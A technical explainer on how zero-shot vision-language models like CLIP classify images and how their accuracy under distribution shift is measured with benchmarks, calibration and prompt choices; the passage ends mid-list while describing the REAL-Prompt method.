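# Out-of-distribution accuracy of zero-shot vision-language models: measuring it, and estimating it without labels

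## How a zero-shot classifier works and what distribution shift means

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a list. The usual approach is supervised learning, in which people collect labelled images of every class and train a neural network on them. The standard source of labels is ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose common version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training images. A vision-language model needs no labelled images of the task. It learns from web images and their accompanying text, and classifies an image by comparing it with the written name of each class. A model used this way is called a zero-shot classifier. To sort warehouse images into "forklift", "pallet" and "person", for example, a user only has to supply those three words.

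Someone who applies a zero-shot classifier to new images needs to know how often it is right. A published ImageNet accuracy holds for ImageNet's photographs, but may not hold for the different images that a warehouse camera produces. If the new images have labels, a well-chosen test can measure accuracy. Otherwise it has to be estimated, usually starting from the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes.

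### CLIP, from image to probability

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), set the pattern for these models. It has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

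They trained both networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, and ranges from -1 to 1.) Training raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2 - N$ combinations, which is why the method is called contrastive.

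Classification reuses the same machinery:

1. Put each class name into a prompt template, such as "a photo of a {class}". The wording affects accuracy.
2. Run the $K$ resulting sentences through the text encoder. This happens once for the whole test set.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $s_k$ between the image and each class sentence.
5. Divide the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ and apply the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

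$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$. The temperature does not change the prediction, but it strongly affects the probabilities. CLIP learns the temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, which multiplies the similarities by about 14, and capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

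Suppose an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with three class sentences.

| Class sentence | Similarity | Probability, multiplier 1 | Probability, multiplier 14.3 | Probability, multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.28 | 34.6% | 50.8% | 95.2% |
| a photo of a fox | 0.25 | 33.5% | 33.1% | 4.7% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.20 | 31.9% | 16.2% | 0.03% |

With the multiplier at its cap, a gap of 0.03 in similarity makes "dog" about 20 times as probable as "fox" ($e^{3} \approx 20$). The similarities in the example are realistic. *Modest-Align* (2025) measured CLIP's scaled similarities on four collections of captioned images and found them concentrated around 30, with the highest average, 30.48, on the COCO photographs. At a multiplier of 100, the cosine is therefore near 0.3 even between an image and its own caption. High confidence from CLIP thus reflects small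 differences in similarity between class sentences, and it depends on which sentences are on the list. Adding a fourth class with a similarity of 0.27 lowers the probability of "dog" from 95% to 71%.

In older computer-vision research, "zero-shot" meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for classifying images from datasets that were absent from training. CLIP, for example, was presumably trained on many captioned pictures of dogs, but not on ImageNet's labelled ones. Their best model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a supervised network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

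### BLIP, BLIP-2 and SigLIP

BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce Research, trains on three objectives. The first is a contrastive objective much like CLIP's. The second, matching, trains the model to classify an image and a text as "matched" or "unmatched". Extra layers inside the text encoder (cross-attention layers) draw on the image while processing the words, and a final linear layer, the matching head, outputs the label. To make this task harder, training favours wrong pairs with high contrastive similarity. The third objective, captioning, trains the model to write the text word by word, given the image. Li and colleagues also used the captioner to write new captions for web images, and the matching head to remove captions that did not fit.

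A user can classify with BLIP in two ways. One is CLIP's procedure, which compares separately computed image and text vectors; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, lists classification among the uses of BLIP's shared vector space. The other is to pass the image through the matching head with each class sentence in turn and choose the class with the highest matching score. The matching head compares words and image regions more closely, but it takes far more computation because 1,000 classes need 1,000 passes for every image, rather than 1,000 passes through the text encoder in total. For image search, Li and colleagues reduced the computation by selecting 128 or 256 candidates by similarity and reranking only those by matching score. The same method would work for a long list of classes.

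The two routes can give different predictions, and their scores mean different things. Each matching score is for a separate yes-or-no question, so the scores for a list of classes need not sum to 1, and a user who wants one probability distribution has to normalise them. An accuracy figure for BLIP is incomplete without the route used to produce it. BLIP is also a less pure case of zero-shot classification than CLIP, because its image encoder started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, whereas Radford and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch.

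*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the successor to BLIP, freezes an existing image encoder (CLIP's own, or one from the related EVA-CLIP) and an existing large language model, and trains only a small network, the Q-Former, to connect them. The Q-Former's first training stage uses the same three kinds of objective as BLIP. Only the second stage uses the language model. The Q-Former summarises an image as 32 vectors instead of one. The similarity of an image and a text is the highest of the 32 vectors' similarities to the text, and the matching score is an average over the 32 vectors. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports retrieval results for the two stages separately, which is sensible because the name "BLIP-2" covers both.

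SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders and changes the training objective. CLIP's softmax makes all the texts in a batch compete for each image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every image-text combination as its own yes-or-no question, with the probability of a match given by the sigmoid function:

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(t\,s+b))}$$

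Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $t$ a learned multiplier and $b$ a learned bias. Training starts with $b$ at -10 to make the initial match probabilities low, because nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatched. At test time, SigLIP's class probabilities typically come from a softmax over the candidate classes' scores instead of a sigmoid, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains, and the bias cancels out. Softmax and sigmoid pick the same class but assign it different confidences, which matters for any method that estimates accuracy from confidence. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that beats the original at zero-shot classification at every model size tested.

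### Two kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is used on. We write $X$ for an image and $Y$ for its correct class.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(X)$, changes, while the correct class for any given image, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Examples include switching from photographs to drawings, using night-time cameras, and compressing images heavily. In label shift, the class shares, $P(Y)$, change, while the distribution of images within each class, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. This happens, for example, when a wildlife camera is moved to a valley with more foxes and fewer cats but otherwise similar surroundings.

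The two act on accuracy through different terms of one formula. If $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ and $a_k$ the share of that class's images which the model gets right, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, a_k .$$

Label shift moves the $\pi_k$ and leaves the $a_k$ alone. Take a model that is right on 90% of cats and 60% of foxes. With equal numbers of each its accuracy is 75%; with one cat to nine foxes it is 63%, though no cat or fox has become any harder to recognise. A change in the images moves the $a_k$ themselves, and knowing the new class shares does nothing to reveal by how much. (There is also concept drift, in which the correct label for the same image changes, for instance because a second team of annotators draws the line between "cup" and "mug" elsewhere.)

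Real datasets tend to mix these kinds of shift. Artificially distorting existing test images changes only the images, because the classes stay the same. With a newly collected test set, we can rarely be sure that only the images have changed.

### Why "out of distribution" is unclear for web-trained models

The term "out-of-distribution" comes from research on supervised models, where it has an exact meaning. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compared many such models, calls the distribution the training data came from "in-distribution" and the other distribution in the comparison "out-of-distribution". This definition is easy to apply to a network trained on ImageNet, since ImageNet's held-out images are in-distribution and sketches gathered from elsewhere are out-of-distribution.

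OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so outsiders cannot check whether they include sketches, or even the test images themselves. Publishing the data helps less than one might hope. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared LAION-400M, a public web collection, with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet images and was a standard out-of-distribution test for years. They searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They then built a new set with much stranger distortions and measured the distance of both sets from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the statistics of their feature vectors. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new set. They conclude that CLIP's good scores on the older tests may partly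 reflect a smaller gap between training and test data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar images.

That conclusion is plausible, but the distances only rank the two test sets. There is no threshold beyond which a set counts as out-of-distribution, and the feature vectors came from a CLIP-trained network. A rigorous measurement would need a precise definition of both the training and the test domain, as Li and colleagues note in calling these shifts fuzzy, but nobody has such a definition for the whole web.

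The same problem affects the in-distribution side of the comparison. ImageNet's validation images are in-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not trained on ImageNet as such. Radford and colleagues regard zero-shot tests on general-purpose benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) as tests of robustness to distribution shift in their own right. BLIP falls somewhere in between because its starting weights were trained on ImageNet.

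It is safer to define distribution shift by the test sets than by the training data. A *reference test set* is the labelled set used as the baseline for measuring a shift, usually ImageNet's validation set. A *shifted test set* differs from it in style, source, viewpoint or quality. Both terms apply to supervised networks and to models whose training data is secret. A drop in accuracy between the two sets describes performance on those sets and doesn't establish whether the model was trained on similar images.

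Out-of-distribution detection is a separate task from measuring accuracy under distribution shift, despite the similar name. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, define it for CLIP as finding images that belong to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what CLIP's training data contained. If the classes are dog, fox and cat, a charcoal drawing of a dog tests accuracy under shift, because the correct class is on the list. A photograph of a tractor should instead be caught by detection, since the softmax will still divide 100% among the three classes even though none is correct. Images from real use can include both kinds, and an accuracy estimate that assumes every image has a correct class will be wrong in proportion to the share of images that have none.

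### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of images for which the predicted class is the correct one. Confidence belongs to a single prediction: it is the largest of the softmax probabilities, 95% in the dog example. Calibration is the match between them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, a model is perfectly calibrated if

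$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

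Calibration matters here because a model's confidence can be measured without labels. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of images, its average confidence equals its accuracy on that set. But the two can also be equal when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, but the calibration error is 10 points. If the mix of easy and hard images changes, average confidence will no longer match accuracy.

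Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer supervised network was much more confident than it was accurate, and that choosing a new temperature on labelled held-out images often fixed this. Changing the temperature leaves every predicted class unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. But they assume that the held-out images and the later test images come from the same distribution, which is not true under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift. Radford and colleagues point out that each step of CLIP's training resembles a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. CLIP's learned temperature suits that problem, and there is no particular reason for it to suit a list of three classes or a thousand.

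Comparisons of accuracy across many models often use a stretched scale, because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The logit scale replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\log(a/(1-a))$, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The probit scale replaces it by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point with a share $a$ of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. Both scales are nearly linear in the middle of the range and stretch the ends. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) used the logit scale because it gave the best straight-line fits between accuracy on an original test set and accuracy on a shifted one. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) fitted such lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The logit scale raised $R^2$, the share of variation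 that the line accounts for, from 0.981 to 0.998 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.996 for ImageNet.

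## Choosing shifted test sets

The standard shifted test sets for image classifiers use some or all of ImageNet's classes but different images. ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs serves as the reference test set. Research on zero-shot classifiers often uses six of these shifted sets.

| Test set | Images | Number | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected by the original procedure | 10,000 per version | 1,000 |
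| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroidery | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
| ObjectNet | household objects in random poses and places | 50,000 | 113 of its 313 |
| ImageNet-C | validation photographs with artificial damage | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 |

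### Sets that share ImageNet's classes

ImageNet-V2 differs least from ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built it by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was significantly lower on the new set, but the ranking of the models barely changed. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images, and doubts that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years. Papers disagree on whether ImageNet-V2 counts as a shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists it among its out-of-distribution tests, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it among its in-distribution ones. ImageNet-V2 has several versions, so each score should be reported with the version used.

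ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the style of the images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions"), using Flickr searches for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and crowd workers to pick out the pictures that showed a lighthouse. The set has 200 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renditions of others, such as radiators, and partly because crowd workers would struggle to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. The 200 classes are therefore probably easier to tell apart than ImageNet's full list. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch. If so, the two sets share images, and good scores on both are partly the same evidence.

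ImageNet-C applies 19 corruptions to the whole validation set at five severities. Papers score it in two ways. The original protocol divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network, and averages the results, so lower scores are better. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* instead uses mean accuracy, for which higher is better.

Web photographs tend to show an object from its usual side and in its usual surroundings. To avoid this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, following instructions that randomized the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. Supervised models did 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet, even though the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. Only 113 of the 313 classes exist in ImageNet, so comparisons with ImageNet must use only those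 classes. Every image also has a red border one pixel wide, which helps people detect whether ObjectNet images have leaked into a training set. Testers must remove the border before running a model on the images.

### What ImageNet-A measures

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A by downloading photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and discarding every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. It also discarded images for which the network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

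This filter fixes ResNet-50's score in advance. If two classifiers, A and B, are each right on 76% of the downloaded photographs and we keep only the ones A gets wrong, A scores 0%. B scores 76% if its errors are independent of A's, and 0% if it fails on exactly the same photographs. Both were equally accurate on the full set, so B's score measures only how much its errors overlap with A's.

The published numbers fit this account. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports ImageNet-A accuracies of 0.8% for a supervised ResNet-50 and 22.8% for a CLIP model with the same type of image encoder. A supervised ResNet-101, a close relative of the filtering network, got 2.7%. But a supervised vision transformer (ViT-B/32), whose architecture is quite different, reached 33.6%, slightly ahead of CLIP's ViT-B/32 at 31.4%. So CLIP's large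 lead over the ResNets is a poor guide to how it compares with supervised models in general. ImageNet-A is more useful for comparing zero-shot models with one another, since the filter used none of them.

ImageNet-A is still widely used. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines it with ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as an out-of-distribution benchmark. ImageNet-A makes up a quarter of a plain average over the four sets, so the separate scores are worth looking up.

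### Decisions that change the score

Suppose a test set covers 200 of ImageNet's classes. The tester can let the model choose among all 1,000 class names or only among the 200. The shorter list can raise accuracy but cannot lower it, because removing wrong candidates keeps correct predictions correct and can fix some errors. For example, a cartoon of a lighthouse might match ImageNet's class "comic book" best when the model uses the full list, but the model cannot make that mistake if the shorter list omits "comic book".

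The reference accuracy must use the same list of classes as the shifted accuracy, because comparing 200-way accuracy on ImageNet-R with 1,000-way accuracy on ImageNet would make the shift look milder than it is. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricted predictions to the same 200 classes on ImageNet-R and on the matching part of ImageNet's validation set. For a practical application, the right list is the one the classifier will use.

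Class names cause trouble when two sets divide the world differently. A set may have one class "dog" where ImageNet has many breeds, and somebody has to decide how the breeds' probabilities combine. Li and colleagues, whose LAION-C set groups ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, take the average over the subclasses:

$$P(c) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k \in S_c} p_k ,$$

where $S_c$ is the set of ImageNet classes that belong to the broad class $c$. The average stops a class with many subclasses from winning by numbers alone, but it can overshoot. Suppose "dog" has 100 subclasses with a total probability of 0.6, and "ball" has 10 with a total of 0.3. The sums favour "dog", while the averages (0.006 against 0.03) favour "ball". A zero-shot classifier has a third option, which is to skip the subclasses and write "a photo of a dog" directly. All three are defensible, and they can give different accuracies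 for the same model and images.

Label errors limit how high any model can score. If 3% of the reference labels and 8% of the shifted labels are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to lose five points to the shift. ImageNet's own labels contain errors. ImageNet-ReaL re-annotates the validation set, correcting many of them and allowing several labels per image. Keeping only the images that a model gets wrong raises the share of bad labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs are mislabelled and a network is right on 76% of the rest. Its errors include about 235 correctly labelled photographs and nearly all 20 mislabelled ones, so the share of bad labels rises from 2% to about 8% unless somebody checks the remaining images by hand.

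Class imbalance matters because there are two averages to choose from. Overall accuracy counts every image equally, and so depends on the class shares $\pi_k$. Per-class average accuracy counts every class equally:

$$\text{per-class average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k .$$

In the earlier example of one cat to nine foxes, overall accuracy is 63% and the per-class average is 75%. The per-class average suits comparing a reference set with a shifted set that has different class shares, because it removes the effect of those shares. But it is noisy, since a class with five images counts as much as a class with 500. Overall accuracy better predicts how often a deployed classifier will be right, if the test set has the same class shares as the application.

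### Test sets from real applications

WILDS is a collection of datasets from real applications, and it is closer to the work of a hospital or a wildlife survey than the sets described so far. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains patches of microscope slides from five hospitals, and the classifier predicts whether a patch shows tumour tissue. The test patches come from a hospital not in the training data. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with test photographs from cameras at new locations. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images of buildings and land in different uses, with test images from later years than the training images.

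These datasets define their shifts for supervised models. A zero-shot classifier never trains on the first four hospitals, so for CLIP the fifth is just another source of slides. The difference between its accuracy on the two groups of hospitals is still useful, because it measures how much accuracy varies from site to site. The class lists are awkward to turn into prompts. Many iWildCam photographs contain no animal and belong to a class called "empty", which has no obvious prompt. The mix of species also changes from camera to camera, so label shift accompanies the change in background.

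DomainNet contains images of 345 classes in six styles, including photographs, paintings, clip art and quick doodles. It is easier to adapt because its photographs can serve as the reference test set for the other five styles, without mapping its classes to ImageNet's.

Researchers often test CLIP on a further group of datasets. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* uses ten, with classes that range from aircraft models and pet breeds to textures and types of land seen from space. These datasets are good for measuring a model's versatility. But each has its own classes, so the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and a dataset of aircraft models combines the effects of harder classes and unfamiliar images, and can't be used to measure the effect of distribution shift alone.

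### LAION-C

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier doubt about ImageNet-C to the other ImageNet variants and to WILDS. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that models trained without the images most similar to the test images lose little accuracy, so familiarity with the test images can't fully explain CLIP's good scores. Still, a test set of images that are rare on the web would avoid the question.

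Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this purpose. They took 273 validation photographs for each of 16 broad classes (such as bird, bottle, chair and tool) and checked by hand that no photograph showed two of the classes. They then applied six distortions, each at five intensities, to produce 131,040 images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes.

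The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G, a very large network, had the highest overall score of the classifiers in the main comparison. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

| Distortion | What it does | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of a grid with a picture of similar colour | 48.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
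| Vertical lines | redraws the image in short, tilted strokes | 53.6 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colours apart | 70.8 | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid | 97.2 | 80.1 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
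| All six | | 67.5 | 54.1 | 47.0 |

LAION-C separates models better than ImageNet does. EVA-G beats a supervised ResNet-50 by 8.6 points on ImageNet (89.8% against 81.2%) and by 47.6 points on LAION-C. The distorted images also retain enough information to be classified. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on distorted training images, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines distortion and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers distortion.

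For a user of zero-shot classifiers, however, Li and colleagues' results have a serious gap, because they don't include CLIP's own zero-shot accuracy with a sentence for each of the 16 classes. The classifiers in the table had all learned from ImageNet's labels, including those that began as CLIP models. The only exceptions were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), general-purpose chat models from 2024, which were given a description of the 16 classes and answered with a word. They were tested on a subset of 48,000 images.

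A model may score well on LAION-C without recognising the object. At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models then classify the image using what remains of the background.

### CounterAnimal and the role of backgrounds

CounterAnimal tests that habit directly, with undistorted photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues built it in four steps:

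1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed wrong labels, damaged images, and photographs in which the animal was small or hidden.
3. They labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. They ran one CLIP model (a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M) and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest the "hard" group.

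The resulting test set contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. Overall, the model's accuracy falls from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. For polar bears, it falls from 97.6% in snow to 70.9% on grass, and for vultures, from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

Step 4 handicaps this one CLIP model much as ImageNet-A handicaps ResNet-50. Other CLIP models also lose accuracy, so the effect is more than an artefact of the filter. But the size of the drop depends on which model did the filtering. Wang, Lin and colleagues leave out the ViT-B/32 encoder and LAION-400M when they study the effect of scale. They find that larger models have smaller drops and that carefully filtered training data helps, but that more data doesn't necessarily help.

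Their most striking claim is that supervised ImageNet models cope better than CLIP. The raw drops are hard to compare, since better models tend to have smaller ones. Pairing models with nearly equal accuracy on the easy group gives a fairer picture:

| Supervised model | Easy | Hard | CLIP model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 | ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 |
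| ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 | ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 |

In these pairs, CLIP ranges from half a point ahead to almost five points behind. This shows that CLIP's advantage on other shifted sets doesn't carry over to this one, but because the filter worked against CLIP, it is only weak evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds much more than supervised models do. Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested two chat models that can read images, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, with only 20 candidate classes per animal. The CLIP figures they print for comparison are identical to those for 1,000 candidates, so they can't show the effect of the shorter list.

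The backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals, put them on a plain grey background and tested CLIP's ViT-L/14 again. The gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but it should have vanished if the backgrounds had caused all of it. They conclude that the hard photographs may be harder for other reasons. Pose and occlusion could be among them, since a vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is probably perched and partly hidden by branches. The experiment used the true label to choose the cut-out, so it can help diagnose the gap but isn't a usable classifier. A version that chose the cut-out without labels left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

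A cleaner design would hold the object fixed and vary only the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a similar benchmark, with 33 classes, from black swans to park benches, each placed on the same series of generated backgrounds (water, snow, forest, desert, indoor scenes and others). The generated backgrounds make the images somewhat less realistic. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal, and notes that the dataset's licence is unknown. For chat models that read images, *OODBench* (2026) automates the selection of out-of-distribution images, so that adding new data sources takes little human work.

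Another weakness peculiar to models that learn from text is that written words in the picture can mislead them. Wang, Jia and colleagues printed the name of a random wrong class at eight places on every ImageNet validation photograph. They report that the performance of CLIP models fell by 34.7% on average, and that these models were far more vulnerable than supervised ones. Warehouse photographs are full of labels and signs, so a test set for a warehouse should include them.

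### A checklist for one's own data

1. Fix the class list first, and write down what each class includes. Use the same list for the reference set and the shifted set.
2. Sample images at random from the place and period of intended use. Never select them by a model's errors.
3. Spread the sample over cameras, sites and days. A hundred consecutive frames from one camera hold little more information than one frame.
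4. Have two people label the images independently, settle their disagreements, and keep a count of them as a guide to label errors.
5. Put images that fit none of the classes in a separate group and report their share.
6. Note the background, the lighting and any visible text for each image, so that accuracy can be compared between groups.
7. Collect enough images. With 1,000 independent images and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points either way; with 100 images it is about 8.5.
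8. Report overall and per-class average accuracy, the number of images per class, the prompt template, and the rule for mapping class names.
9. Keep the images off the public web, or mark them as ObjectNet does, so that later models don't train on them unnoticed.

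## Writing and choosing prompts

Besides choosing test images and a class list, a tester has to write the text that the model compares with each image. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) reports three ImageNet accuracies for the CLIP ViT-B/16 model: 64.18% with bare class names, 66.92% with the template "A photo of {}.", and 68.57% with 80 templates that OpenAI wrote by hand. The network and the images are the same each time, so zero-shot accuracy depends on the prompts as well as the model.

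When Allingham and colleagues ran the tests themselves, all three figures came out 0.2 to 0.6 points lower, because their software resized the images slightly differently. Their results (in percent) also cover four shifted sets:

| Prompts | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 63.94 | 57.97 | 74.92 | 44.12 | 46.01 |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.37 | 60.46 | 73.78 | 45.84 | 47.47 |
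| 80 templates | 68.31 | 61.83 | 77.31 | 47.65 | 49.13 |

Adding "A photo of" to the prompt raises accuracy on ImageNet by 2.4 points and lowers it by 1.1 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so the measured effect of the distribution shift changes by 3.6 points even though the model and images stay the same.

### How a prompt ensemble works

With several templates, each class has several text vectors, and the ensemble uses their average. If $t_{p,k}$ is the vector for template $p$ and class $k$, and $v$ is the image vector, the score of class $k$ is

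$$s_k = v \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} t_{p,k} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} v \cdot t_{p,k}.$$

Averaging a class's text vectors is the same as averaging their similarities with the image. Suppose a drawing of a dog has a similarity of 0.26 with "a photo of a dog", 0.30 with "a drawing of a dog", and 0.27 with both of the fox sentences. The photo template alone gives the prediction "fox", while the average of the two templates gives "dog", by 0.28 to 0.27. Many implementations also rescale the average vector to length 1. Without this step, a class whose templates give widely scattered vectors is at a disadvantage because its average vector is shorter.

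For 1,000 classes, 80 templates require 80,000 runs of the text encoder, but classifying an image afterwards takes no more computation than with a single template.

The template matters for two reasons. Allingham and colleagues point out that web captions seldom consist of one word, so a full sentence is closer to the text CLIP trained on. The text encoder also mixes the template with the class. If it simply added a "template part" to a "class part", the template would add the same amount to every class's score and could never change the prediction. In *AutoCLIP*, Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi (2023) used random vectors to simulate different amounts of mixing. A plain average over the templates worked well when there was little mixing, but with more mixing it helped to favour the templates that fitted the image.

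### Naming the domain

The simplest way to improve a prompt is to name the kind of image being classified. On Resisc45, a set of satellite images, Allingham and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53.74% with bare class names, 55.96% with "A photo of {}." and 65.44% with templates hand-written for that dataset. Generic templates helped less, and an equal average over a mixed pool of 247 templates reached only 58.70%. For a warehouse camera, a suitable prompt might be "a grainy security-camera image of a {class}".

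The gain depends on the model as well as on the images. LiT, a relative of CLIP, trains a text encoder to match a frozen, pretrained image encoder. On a dataset of car models, "A photo of {}." raised CLIP's accuracy from 61.60% to 63.45% but lowered that of a large LiT model from 90.36% to 82.07%. On ImageNet, the same LiT model scored between 78.2% and 78.6% with all three kinds of prompt. OpenAI wrote its templates for CLIP, and they may not suit other models.

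### Better class names

The choice of class name can reduce accuracy more than the choice of template. Ge, Ren and colleagues, in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, examined ImageNet images for which the right class was among CLIP's top five but not first. Some names were too specific: CLIP put 96% of the images in the class "tusker" into other elephant classes with "elephant" in their names, such as "Asian elephant". Other names were too general: most images in the class "balloon" show hot-air balloons, and CLIP classified most of them as airships.

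Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, trace many failures to names that are rare in the training captions. They found that accuracy on a class rises with the number of captions that mention it. CLIP is right on fewer than 10% of the images of some ImageNet classes, including the night snake. Their remedy, REAL-Prompt, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for common ways of referring to each class.
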